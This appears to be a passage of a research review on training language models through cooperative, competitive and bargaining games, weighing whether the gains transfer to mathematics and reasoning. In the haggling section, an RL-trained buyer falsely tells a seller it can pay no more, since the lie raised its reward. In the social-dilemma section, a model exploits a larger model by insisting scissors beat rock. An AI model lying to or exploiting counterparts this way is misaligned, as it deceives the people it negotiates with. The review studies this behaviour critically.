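To find out what the cooperative game, Hanabi, contributes, Yuan and colleagues used the MARSHAL algorithm to train another model on only tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. It averaged 75.24 in MAD and 80.34 in AutoGen, 0.7 and 1.8 points below the generalist. They take the AutoGen gap as proof that cooperative games are necessary for transfer to cooperative tasks. But the poker specialist reached 81.54 in AutoGen after training on only one of those two games, so the run without Hanabi may have gone badly. That run's Hanabi scores also suggest this.

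| Training | Mini Hanabi (% of maximum) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.5 |
| Kuhn Poker | 45.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | 24.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 |
| All three | 54.3 |

Training on either competitive game alone raised the Hanabi score by 15 points or more, but training on both together lowered it. Yuan and colleagues say a model trained only on competitive games naturally fails to acquire cooperative skills, but the single-game results contradict this. Nothing about the games explains why training on both should be so much worse than training on either one. Comparing the generalist with the model trained on both competitive games probably exaggerates the benefit of adding Hanabi to training.

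### What the Hanabi score measures

The tic-tac-toe specialist's result deserves more attention than Yuan and colleagues give it. It improved at Hanabi 80% as much as the Hanabi specialist did, without training on the game. The two were also close on Simple Hanabi, a harder three-colour version that none of the models had trained on, where the tic-tac-toe specialist scored 29.8% of the maximum and the Hanabi specialist 33.9%.

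Tic-tac-toe has no partner, no clues and no hidden information, so it can't have taught the model to read a partner's intentions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it taught turn-by-turn planning, which is useful in many games. But some of the improvement came from learning to keep replies short enough to finish a turn. When they trained a tic-tac-toe specialist without the incentive for short replies, it scored 38.2% on Mini Hanabi instead of 50.5%. It lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games because its replies were too long, compared with 9.6% for the usual version.

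On these figures, only about a fifth of the Hanabi specialist's improvement needed practice with a partner, which complicates using game scores to measure cooperative capability.

### How the teams fail

The best evidence that MARSHAL improves work with other agents comes from an analysis of mistakes. Yuan and colleagues classified the errors MAD made on GPQA-Diamond before and after training. Failures of system design, such as bad formatting or endless repetition, fell by about 7%. Inter-agent misalignment, or failures in how the agents deal with each other, fell by 11.5%, mostly because fewer agents drifted off the task or ignored what another agent had written.

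They also quote some of the specialist's reasoning. In a game of Hanabi, it receives a clue about its only red card and considers whether its partner wants it to play the card. In AutoGen, the same model notices that the assistant has answered without the word that closes the conversation, and suggests that the assistant may be unsure. In both passages the model considers what its partner is thinking, but two chosen examples can't show how often it does this or whether the untrained model does it too.

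The failure count is for the generalist, which trained on Hanabi and two competitive games. It shows that training on this mixture was associated with better teamwork in a debate, but not how much Hanabi contributed. The same count for each specialist would help show that.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-8B. The generalist's average rose from 82.49 to 85.09 in MAD and from 79.68 to 83.58 in AutoGen. Before training, the model scored 95.0% on MATH500 in MAD but only 88.8% in AutoGen, where the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 93.4%. The low AutoGen score evidently came from problems in the exchange between agents rather than weak mathematics. After training, the model scored 94.4% in AutoGen, so at least part of the gain there seems to come from better handling of the conversation.

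### Training on rated Hanabi moves

Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on full Hanabi without self-play. They first had 17 language models play in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others scored below 10. The best averaged between 15 and 18, roughly the level of the weakest quarter of 80,699 games between people. Hanabi skill therefore seems to rise with general reasoning ability.

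The training data consisted of about 6,000 positions from 160 games played by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, along with o3's rating, from −1 to 1, of every legal move. Qwen3-4B-Instruct received one position at a time, wrote out its reasoning and chose a move. Its reward was o3's rating of that move.

Unlike in self-play, the model never plays on from the position its move creates, so training never tests whether a partner understood its clue. The reward also comes from a stronger model, o3, rather than from the result of the game. Anything the model learns about partners therefore depends on o3's assessment of how a partner would interpret each move.

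On new card deals, reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 4.8 to 12.3, or 156%, when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about each card. When the model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn, the score rose from 1.7 to 8.3. Imitation again did worse than reinforcement learning. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a version to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, the score rose by only about one point.

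Some of the improvement was in understanding the rules. Ramesh and colleagues print a reply that the untrained model gave at the start of a game, when every stack was empty. The model wrote that it couldn't legally play any card because no stack had been started, though any 1 would start one. It then gave its partner a clue about 3s, though nobody could play a 3 yet. A model that misunderstands the rules this badly can gain many points by learning them, before it needs to infer anyone's intentions.

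Tests outside Hanabi gave mixed results.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first 200 games (% won) | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Group guessing game, second 200 games (% won) | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| EventQA, 64,000 tokens | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| IFBench, average of ten attempts | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| AIME 2025, average of ten attempts | 48.7 | 50.0 |
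| AIME 2025, solved at least once in ten | 73.3 | 73.3 |

In the group guessing game, ten copies of the model each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The players can't see one another's guesses and aren't told how many players there are. The only feedback after each round is whether the sum was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 300 and the guesses add up to 280. If every player goes up by 4, the sum becomes 320, and if they all then go down by 4, it returns to 280. The sum can swing back and forth for all 50 rounds unless some players keep their guesses the same or change them by less than others do.

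The gain of 11 to 12 points may reflect improved cooperation, with the model learning to expect the other players to react, or the model may have learned only to change its guesses in smaller steps, without considering the other players. Either would help it win more often.

EventQA tests whether a model can follow events through a very long text. The gains there grew with the length of the text, and Ramesh and colleagues attribute them to the model's practice at keeping notes on a changing game. Since the test involves no partner, the benefits of this cooperative training extended beyond social tasks. Mathematics hardly improved, though. The AIME average rose by less than half a problem per attempt, and the number of problems solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 22 out of 30. Scores on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, barely changed.

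### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found larger gains on tasks involving other agents than on mathematics done alone. Ramesh and colleagues' model improved by 11 to 12 points in the guessing game and by 1.3 points on AIME. MARSHAL's Hanabi specialist improved by 2.4 points in AutoGen and by 1.3 points working alone, and most of the gain from working alone came from the doubtful AQUA-RAT scores. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve cooperative skill without improving everything else.

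These gains don't show that the cooperative reward is responsible, however, because MARSHAL's poker specialist shows the same pattern even more strongly, gaining 2.4 points in AutoGen and 0.6 alone. Ramesh and colleagues did not train a model on a competitive game for comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of practising any long game with hidden cards.

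The small gains in mathematics also don't show that cooperative games are worse for reasoning. Both studies began with models that could already follow instructions and solve hard problems, and competitive games also improve such models only slightly. Testing whether Hanabi can match SPIRAL's best result would require training the same base model on Hanabi by self-play and running the same eight benchmarks. Ramesh and colleagues propose online self-play as a next step, but they would start from the model they have already trained.

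### Cooperative training tested on other games

Two further studies from 2026 trained models on cooperative language games but looked for transfer mainly in other games. Momentè and colleagues trained models to imitate records of successful play. In some of the games, one player describes a grid and a partner draws it or picks it out. Training on these spatial games improved play at purely verbal ones such as Taboo. Often, though, training on one game improved play at a second, while training on the second made play at the first worse. Because the models learned by imitation, these results may not carry over to self-play.

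In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) did use self-play, on one cooperative and one competitive game. In the cooperative game, a speaker and a listener see the same set of objects. The speaker has one of these in mind as the target and names one of its features per turn until the listener can identify it. If the speaker says "circle" when "rough" would have been more helpful for identifying a rough circle, the listener can rule out that object, because the speaker would have said "rough" if it were the target. Both players get the same reward, which is highest when they finish in as few turns as two perfectly rational players would need. For a target with four features that rational players could identify in two turns, taking three turns cuts the reward from 1 to about 0.25.

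The competitive game is the version of Taboo that SPAG used. Wang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, adding a term that estimates how a change in one player's behaviour will affect what the other player learns. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B and report better results than standard methods on γ-bench, a collection of other strategic tasks for several agents. Their two games are more alike than Hanabi and tic-tac-toe, since both are short conversations about a hidden target. Training separate models on each game and testing them on mathematics and science as well would therefore be a good way to compare cooperative and competitive practice.

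## Does training on bargaining and social dilemmas improve anything else?

It is largely unknown whether practice at real bargaining improves a model's mathematics or coding. In five recent studies, researchers trained language models on bargaining or social dilemmas, but none lists a mathematics or coding score among its main results. The studies do show that the reward largely determines what a model learns from negotiating. Several models became much better at getting a good deal for themselves, and some did so mostly at the other side's expense.

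SPIRAL's trading game did raise mathematics scores, but its zero-sum reward makes it a poor stand-in for bargaining.

### What zero-sum scoring throws away

Suppose A and B each hold some wheat and some wood. A values a unit of wheat at 5 and a unit of wood at 15, and B values them the other way round. If A gives B one unit of wheat for one unit of wood, each gives up something they value at 5 and gets something they value at 15, so both gain 10.

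In SPIRAL and GAMESMITH, the player whose holdings grow more in value wins. Here both players' holdings grow by 10, so the game is a draw, as it would be if they had never traded.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, use a formula that covers this reward and its alternatives. If $X$ is A's gain and $Y$ is B's, A's reward is

$$R_A = X + \lambda Y,$$

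and B's is the same with the letters swapped. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 makes the game zero-sum, 0 rewards each player for their own gain, and 1 gives both players the total.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | A's reward, λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 1 wheat for 1 wood | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| A gives 1 wheat for 2 wood | 25 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
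| A gives 1 wood for 2 wheat | −5 | −25 | 20 | −5 | −30 |

Zero-sum scoring gives A the same reward for the last two trades, although one leaves both players better off and the other leaves both worse off. SPIRAL and GAMESMITH discard even more information, because they keep only the sign of the difference between the players' results and count either trade as a win for A.

B does better by refusing both trades. In general, whoever gains less from a trade loses the game by accepting it, so two players who knew each other's values would have no reason to trade. This is true even though GAMESMITH requires that some trades benefit both sides. Decisive trades happen when a player misjudges, and a model that learns to estimate what its partner wants will use the estimate to find offers the partner should reject.

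### One negotiation game under three rewards

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the game Deal or No Deal with each of the three settings of $\lambda$. Two players discuss how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows only their own values for the items. Each then privately claims a share, and both score zero unless the two claims add up exactly to the items available.

In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the dialogues that had scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds. They also had people play 1,175 games with the models.

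| Reward | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Total gain (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The highest possible averages between copies are 7.5 and 15. GPT-4, without training, scored 4.3 and 8.8.

Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often. The untrained model reached one with its copy in 6.8% of games, which rose to 96.4% after training with the own-gain reward and 91.0% with the total-gain reward. Dividing the own-gain scores by these rates gives about 6 points per agreement both before and after training. Liao and colleagues found no upward trend in scores among games with people that ended in agreement. They conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and stopped inventing items, but gained little strategic skill.

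Training with the total-gain reward made the copies better at finding joint gains with each other. The share of games ending in a deal where neither player could do better without the other doing worse rose from 5.8% to 89.6%, compared with 46.0% under the own-gain reward. When the model trained on total gain played with people, the share was only 38%.

Training with the zero-sum reward failed. The model learned to submit the items its opponent should get instead of the ones it wanted. Two copies that both do this still make compatible claims, but their claims clash with anyone else's. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement, and the model didn't improve against GPT-4 either. Researchers worry about private conventions like this in Hanabi, a cooperative game, but here the convention arose under a competitive reward. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure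 to the small number of games that earned any reward, so it may be due more to how rarely GPT-3.5 could finish a game than to zero-sum training itself.

They ran no tests of general ability. They mention SOTOPIA-π, a project that uses a similar method on a wider set of social tasks.

### Haggling over a price

Two studies from 2026 rewarded models partly or wholly for their own share of the gain from a sale. The buyer has a secret maximum price, the seller has a secret minimum, and any price in between benefits both. The total gain is the difference between these limits, and the price only determines how the two sides split it. Total gains therefore depend only on how often they reach a deal when one is possible.

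In the first, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as a buyer of real Amazon products. An untrained copy of the same model played the seller. With budget $B$, seller's cost $C$ and agreed price $P$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

The buyer gets a reward of 0 for walking away and −1 for offering more than its budget. In one example, a bottle of cologne had a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The trained buyer paid $30, for a reward of (56 − 30)/(56 − 23.24), or about 0.79. The untrained model raised its offer to the full $56 on its second turn, which left it with no gain.

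| Buyer | Deals closed | Buyer's share of the gain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73.4% | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.766 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, untrained | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0.402 |

Against this seller, the trained buyer took almost twice the share GPT-5.4 took and closed as many deals. Training therefore increased both the joint gains and the buyer's share of them, compared with the same model before training.

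The results changed when the seller was GPT-5.4, which the buyer hadn't met in training. The trained buyer took 0.41 of the gain and closed 75.0% of deals. GPT-5.4 as buyer took only 0.18 but closed 91.4%, so the trained buyer did better for itself but lost more of the possible joint gain. The published rewards for these two buyers are identical to their shares, which is inconsistent with failed deals earning zero. Multiplying each share by the deal rate gives about 0.31 and 0.17, so the trained buyer is still ahead.

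Liu, Chen and colleagues report that during training the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. It then raised its offers, and deals recovered. Finally it lowered them again but kept sellers talking for longer. In the cologne negotiation it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher, although it still had $26 to spare. This false statement increased its reward. When the seller begged for a better price, the trained buyer took 0.70 of the gain and closed 76.6% of deals, while GPT-5.4 took 0.42 and closed 89.3%.

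*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from reinforcement learning. The study began with a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and closed the most deals, both as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions, so a model can bargain hard without losing deals.

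The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. Each model could earn up to 1.5 points for using the negotiation software correctly and making consistent offers, and up to 1 point for its share of the gain.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share in most cases, and reinforcement learning then lowered it again. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8B model increased its share from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation, then rose to 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

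Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward, which gives a model no points for its share whether it sensibly walks away or accepts a deal that loses money. The model therefore isn't trained to refuse a bad price. When no price could suit both sides, the 8B seller accepted less than its own minimum in 4.0% of negotiations with o3-mini before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

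There is also a simpler explanation for why the 14B seller gave up its larger share, which is that a smaller share of almost every deal was worth more in total. Before training, it closed 97.3% of possible deals and took 39.4% of the gain in them, or about 38% of everything available. After imitation, it took at most 68% of the gain in any price range but closed only 49.3% of deals, so it could collect no more than about 34% of everything available. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 40%.

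### Contracts with several terms

A contract with several terms allows trades like wheat for wood. A seller who cares most about price can accept an earlier delivery date in return for more money, and both sides gain if the buyer cares most about delivery.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four Gemma 4 models, with effective sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts as sellers. Each contract had seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain was the other's loss. On others, the two sides might want the same thing or care to different degrees. The seller's reward was its own gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, with small deductions for badly formatted or very long negotiations. The sellers negotiated with two GPT models in training, and with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra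 in testing.

This study is especially useful here because it also measured the buyer's results. The table shows how much each side's result changed compared with the untrained seller, counting only negotiations that both versions of the seller closed. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
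|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | Standard | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 |
| 4.5B | Standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12B | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 2.3B | Tripled | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5B | Tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the standard rate, the two larger sellers improved the most, but 88% and 93% of their gains came out of the buyer's share. The changes in their joint results are too small to tell from zero. At the tripled rate, about half of their gain was new value. The reward was the same at both rates, so how much a model learned about joint gains depended on a technical setting unrelated to cooperation. However, the researchers trained each seller only once per setting, and another run might give a different split.

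They also tried ten times the standard rate on the smallest model. The model's result rose by 0.105 and the buyer's fell by 0.105, so the joint gain was zero. Most of the model's overall improvement came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers. Testing against only one familiar opponent would not have shown how uneven the improvement was.

The scores follow general ability only loosely. Within the Gemma family, larger models scored higher even before training. But the untrained 12B model scored 0.525, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) when those models played the seller, although some settings differed.

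### Why ordinary reinforcement learning turns greedy

Unlike sales, social dilemmas tempt each player to betray the other. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the partner cooperates with probability $c$, the average payoffs in one round are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3c, \qquad \text{defect: } 5c + (1 - c) = 1 + 4c.$$

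Defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does, by $1 + c$ on average. At $c = 0.8$, defecting earns 4.2 and cooperating earns 2.4. Defection therefore gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more common. The partner is a copy of the model and changes in the same way, so $c$ falls until both players defect and earn 1 each.

In a repeated game, a partner who retaliates can make betrayal unprofitable, but the model has to train with such a partner to learn this. Ordinary reinforcement learning also treats the partner's strategy as fixed during each update, so a move gets no credit for teaching the partner to behave better in future.

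*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports this drift in three games, in every Qwen, Llama and Gemma model the researchers trained. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out fairly cooperative and ended up defecting.

Trust-and-Split is the most informative of the three games. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a secret rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players send one message each, then claim coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

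If both players claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets all ten, worth 100, for an average of 50. Over many rounds each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so both do better by claiming nothing when they hold the losing hand.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning sent each other accurate messages about their hands, then each claimed all the coins. They could share the information needed for both to gain, but had no incentive to act on it. In this report's terms, training had changed their cooperative disposition more than their capability.

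One remedy is to reward each player for the sum of both payoffs ($\lambda = 1$ in Liao and colleagues' formula). This produced almost perfect cooperation between copies, but the resulting models were easy to exploit.

| Training | Average payoff with a copy | Average payoff against a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

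### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Advantage Alignment, the method in the last row, keeps each player's own reward but changes the advantage. For the move in round $t$, the model uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

in place of its own advantage $A^1_t$. Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage from the same round. The sum adds up the model's own advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the game has been going better than expected and negative if it has been going worse. The number $\gamma$ gives less weight to rounds further back, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term.

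Suppose a greedy move has an advantage of 1 for the model and −2 for the partner, and set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 1 for simplicity. If earlier rounds went well and the sum is 1, the new advantage is

$$1 + (-2)(1) = -1,$$

and training discourages the greedy move. If earlier rounds went badly and the sum is −1, the new advantage is

$$1 + (-2)(-1) = 3,$$

and training encourages greed more strongly than before. The model therefore learns to be generous when the game is going well and to retaliate when it is going badly, much like the strategy of tit-for-tat.

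A partner that learns from its own rewards then has a reason to cooperate. Piche and colleagues tested this by freezing an Advantage Alignment model and training a new, purely self-interested model against it, and the new model learned to cooperate. When they trained a self-interested model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, it learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

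The method needs the partner's advantage estimates during training, which are easy to get when one group trains both players, but the finished model doesn't need them. For the method to work well, the model must also sometimes play against older versions of itself, and the baseline must compare games that started from the same random conditions. Without the older opponents, training on a game where players divide items without exchanging messages ended in greedy play.

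However, two of the eight runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became greedy, and all three runs with Olmo3 7B broke down and produced malformed text. Even the successful models earned more than partners who always cooperated in Trust-and-Split, 44.9 compared with 37.1.

This training mostly changes when a model is willing to cooperate, so it could plausibly have no effect on the model's mathematics and coding. Piche and colleagues compare payoffs in the games, so their main results can't confirm this.

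### Games with hidden roles

In social-deduction games such as Werewolf, players have secret roles and usually win or lose as a team, so they cooperate with some players and deceive others. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained models on six of these games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The other players were models that received no such training.

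The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a team of good players tries to complete missions that hidden evil players can sabotage, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 during training. A win depends on what every player says and does over a long game, so it is hard to tell from a win which of the model's statements helped.

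Rewarding a narrower skill worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave models partial game records and trained them to identify the players' hidden roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Good players always outnumber evil ones in Avalon, so the starting score was no better than the model would get by calling everyone good, but the final score was clearly higher. Four other models of different families or sizes also improved in Werewolf. The researchers mark another Avalon result as a placeholder, which suggests the work isn't quite finished.

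The models also seemed to learn to use evidence. In Werewolf, training raised a score for identifying the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 when measured after one day of discussion, but from 0.34 to 0.75 when measured after three days. A model that had only learned the right answer format would probably have improved about equally at each stage.

This is the understanding part of cooperative capability, and it looks much like ordinary reasoning from evidence, so training it might help with logic problems. Vision-Zero's spy game is weak evidence that it does, but part of that training was close to an ordinary problem with a checkable answer. Zhang and colleagues' main findings are about play in these games and how people judge it, so they don't add evidence about mathematics or coding.

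### How far anyone has tested the gains

The bargaining studies do test whether skills survive a change of opponent or setting, which is near transfer.

| Study | Test furthest from the training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Playing with people | Large gains, mostly from reaching agreement |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 as seller | Larger share than untrained models, fewer deals than GPT-5.4 |
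| Bergemann and colleagues | o3-mini as opponent | Imitation's gains carried over, then reinforcement learning removed them |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Selling a used car to new buyers | Two of eight gains clearly above zero |
| Piche and colleagues | A new model trained against theirs | The new model learned to cooperate |

The used-car result is a reason to be cautious about expecting transfer to less similar tasks. The negotiations differed from those in training only in their subject, yet most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. With only 128 negotiations per seller, though, the test may have missed real improvements.

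There are reasons to expect little effect on mathematics. All these reinforcement learning studies started from models that could already follow instructions, and training on competitive games also does little for such models. The training may not involve much reasoning either. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers write two or three sentences and then an offer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues limited each reply during training to 300 tokens, including the private reasoning. Practice with short replies could even make models worse at mathematics. In GAMESMITH, models that learned to give moves without reasoning scored far lower than they had before training.

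On the other hand, a buyer inferring a seller's limit from a series of offers reasons much like a poker player facing a bet. If SPIRAL's gain from poker came from weighing probabilities, bargaining for one's own profit might produce it too. If the gain came mainly from learning to finish an answer in the right form, almost any bargaining game with a strict format might produce it.

Running MATH500 on the 30B buyer before and after its training would be a quick first check. A better experiment would train one base model on Deal or No Deal three times, with $\lambda$ at −1, 0 and 1, and then run SPIRAL's eight benchmarks on each version. The rules, the conversations and the amount of training would be the same, so a difference in mathematics scores would have to come from the reward or from chance, and we could distinguish the two by repeating the runs.

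## What in the training produces the gain?

Games could improve a model's mathematics in at least four ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| The model picks up habits of reasoning in play, such as working through cases | The habits become more common in its mathematics, and solutions that use them succeed more often |
| An improving opponent keeps the task at the right difficulty | Self-play works better than practice against an opponent that never changes |
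| The model practises predicting another agent | Puzzles with no other agent produce a smaller gain, or none |
| Training draws out abilities the model already had (elicitation) | The model succeeds more often on each attempt, but many attempts reveal no problems it couldn't have solved before |

These causes can work together. A model may already be able to work through cases before training, but training may make it do so more often only if its opponent is well matched.

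### Habits of reasoning

Liu and colleagues looked for habits in what their model wrote. They collected 290 games of Kuhn Poker, concentrating on wins, and 46,792 attempts at problems from MATH500, AIME, OlympiadBench and Minerva. The texts came from the start of training, step 128 and the end. GPT-4.1 read samples and named the patterns that kept recurring, then searched all the texts for the three that appeared in both poker and mathematics. Late in training, the rates were:

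| Pattern | Games | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

The average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6 during the same training. Liu and colleagues call the first row near-perfect transfer, because listing cases is the same skill in poker and algebra. They think calculating expected values transferred less because few mathematics problems require it.

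But two similar percentages don't measure how much of a habit transferred. If a student lists cases in 72% of chess positions and 71% of algebra problems, chess may have had nothing to do with the algebra. Better evidence would be a habit that grows more after game training than after some other training. Liu and colleagues compared three stages of their model, but they didn't label the reasoning of a model trained on something else, such as ordinary mathematics problems. Training on mathematics also raises scores, and it might make case analysis just as common.

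The labels also record whether a habit appears, not whether it helps. In one published example of pattern recognition, a model playing poker holds a Jack, the lowest card. It writes that its opponent has won twice with a King, and that a bet might exploit the opponent's "aggressive calling pattern". But a bet with the lowest card makes money only if the opponent folds, so this is a poor plan against someone who calls a lot.

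A mathematics example involving expected values has a similar problem. The model has to find the average of $A + BC + DEF$ over all ways of assigning six given numbers to the letters. The numbers add up to −2, so each letter averages −1/3, and the model takes the average of $BC$ to be $(-1/3)^2 = 1/9$. That step would be valid if B and C were independent, but they aren't, because each number is assigned to only one letter. For example, if there were only two letters and the numbers were 1 and −1, each letter would average 0, but their product would always be −1. The model's habit of calculating expected values may have come from poker, but here it leads to a mistake.

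A third example follows one problem through training. The task is to round some ages in the history of the universe to the nearest power of ten. At step 16 the model writes continuous prose and gives the universe's present age as 14 billion years. At step 128 it sets out three separate cases but still answers 13.8 billion. At step 400 it gives 10 billion, which is correct. The model was separating the cases well before it got the right answer, and the later change was that it followed the instruction to round.

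In some prompts, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to find the clearest examples of transfer and explain why patterns transfer well, which assumes that transfer occurs. They checked some labels by hand but don't report a rate of agreement. The game figures are also rough. If each stage contributed the same number of games, each late-stage figure is based on about 97 games and has a margin of error of up to ten points.

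Labels of this kind can show that the model's style changed, but showing that the style caused the better scores would require changing it while keeping everything else the same. STRATAGEM comes closest because it directly rewarded abstract and developing reasoning, but its comparison with SPIRAL has the weaknesses described earlier.

There is better evidence that the model learned something flexible about the games themselves. Liu and colleagues tested it on larger versions of the three training games and compared it with the model trained to imitate expert play.

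| Win rate | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn Poker with five cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Negotiation over eight resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

The self-play model won 53.9% of its games of ordinary three-card poker, and its win rate dropped very little when the deck grew to five cards. It couldn't have done this by memorising the correct moves for a Jack, Queen and King. The imitation model's win rate fell from 43.6% to 28.6%. Playing with a larger deck is near transfer, though, and a model can calculate well with five cards without using the same calculations in algebra.

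### An opponent that keeps up

To test the value of an improving opponent, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn Poker against opponents that stayed the same. Training against random moves collapsed. Training against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, gave these results:

| Opponent in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average of all eight |
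|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.4 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | 64.0 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Gemini | 69.2 | 5.2 | 29.8 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 33.4 |
| Itself | 76.4 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 37.0 | 57.7 | 43.4 |

In SPIRAL, the model trained by self-play scored ten points higher than the one trained against Gemini and nearly fourteen higher than the one trained against Mistral. All three practised the same poker game, so learning the rules and how to write a legal move can't be enough to produce SPIRAL's gain. Training against Gemini still raised MMLU-Pro by 8.3 points and GPQA by 4.7, but scores on competition mathematics fell.

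Liu and colleagues think the model exploited weaknesses in its fixed opponent instead of learning to reason, and they cite its win rate against Gemini, which rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. But a model that was really improving would also win more often. They treat a similar rise as progress in a separate test, where the model trained by self-play on three games raised its win rate at Kuhn Poker against a related Gemini model from 6.25% to 62.5%.

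The 0% at step 16 suggests another explanation. If a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and the model wins with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is

$$4p(1-p).$$

If a model wins a fraction $p$ of its games, the variance of its results, scaled to a maximum of 1, is $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 when the model wins half its games, 0.19 when it wins one in twenty, and 0 when it always loses. With no variation in the results, every advantage shrinks towards zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The model therefore learns little from a strong fixed opponent early in training, or from a very weak one later. Self-play keeps $p$ near one half automatically. If this is why self-play works, a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength might work nearly as well.

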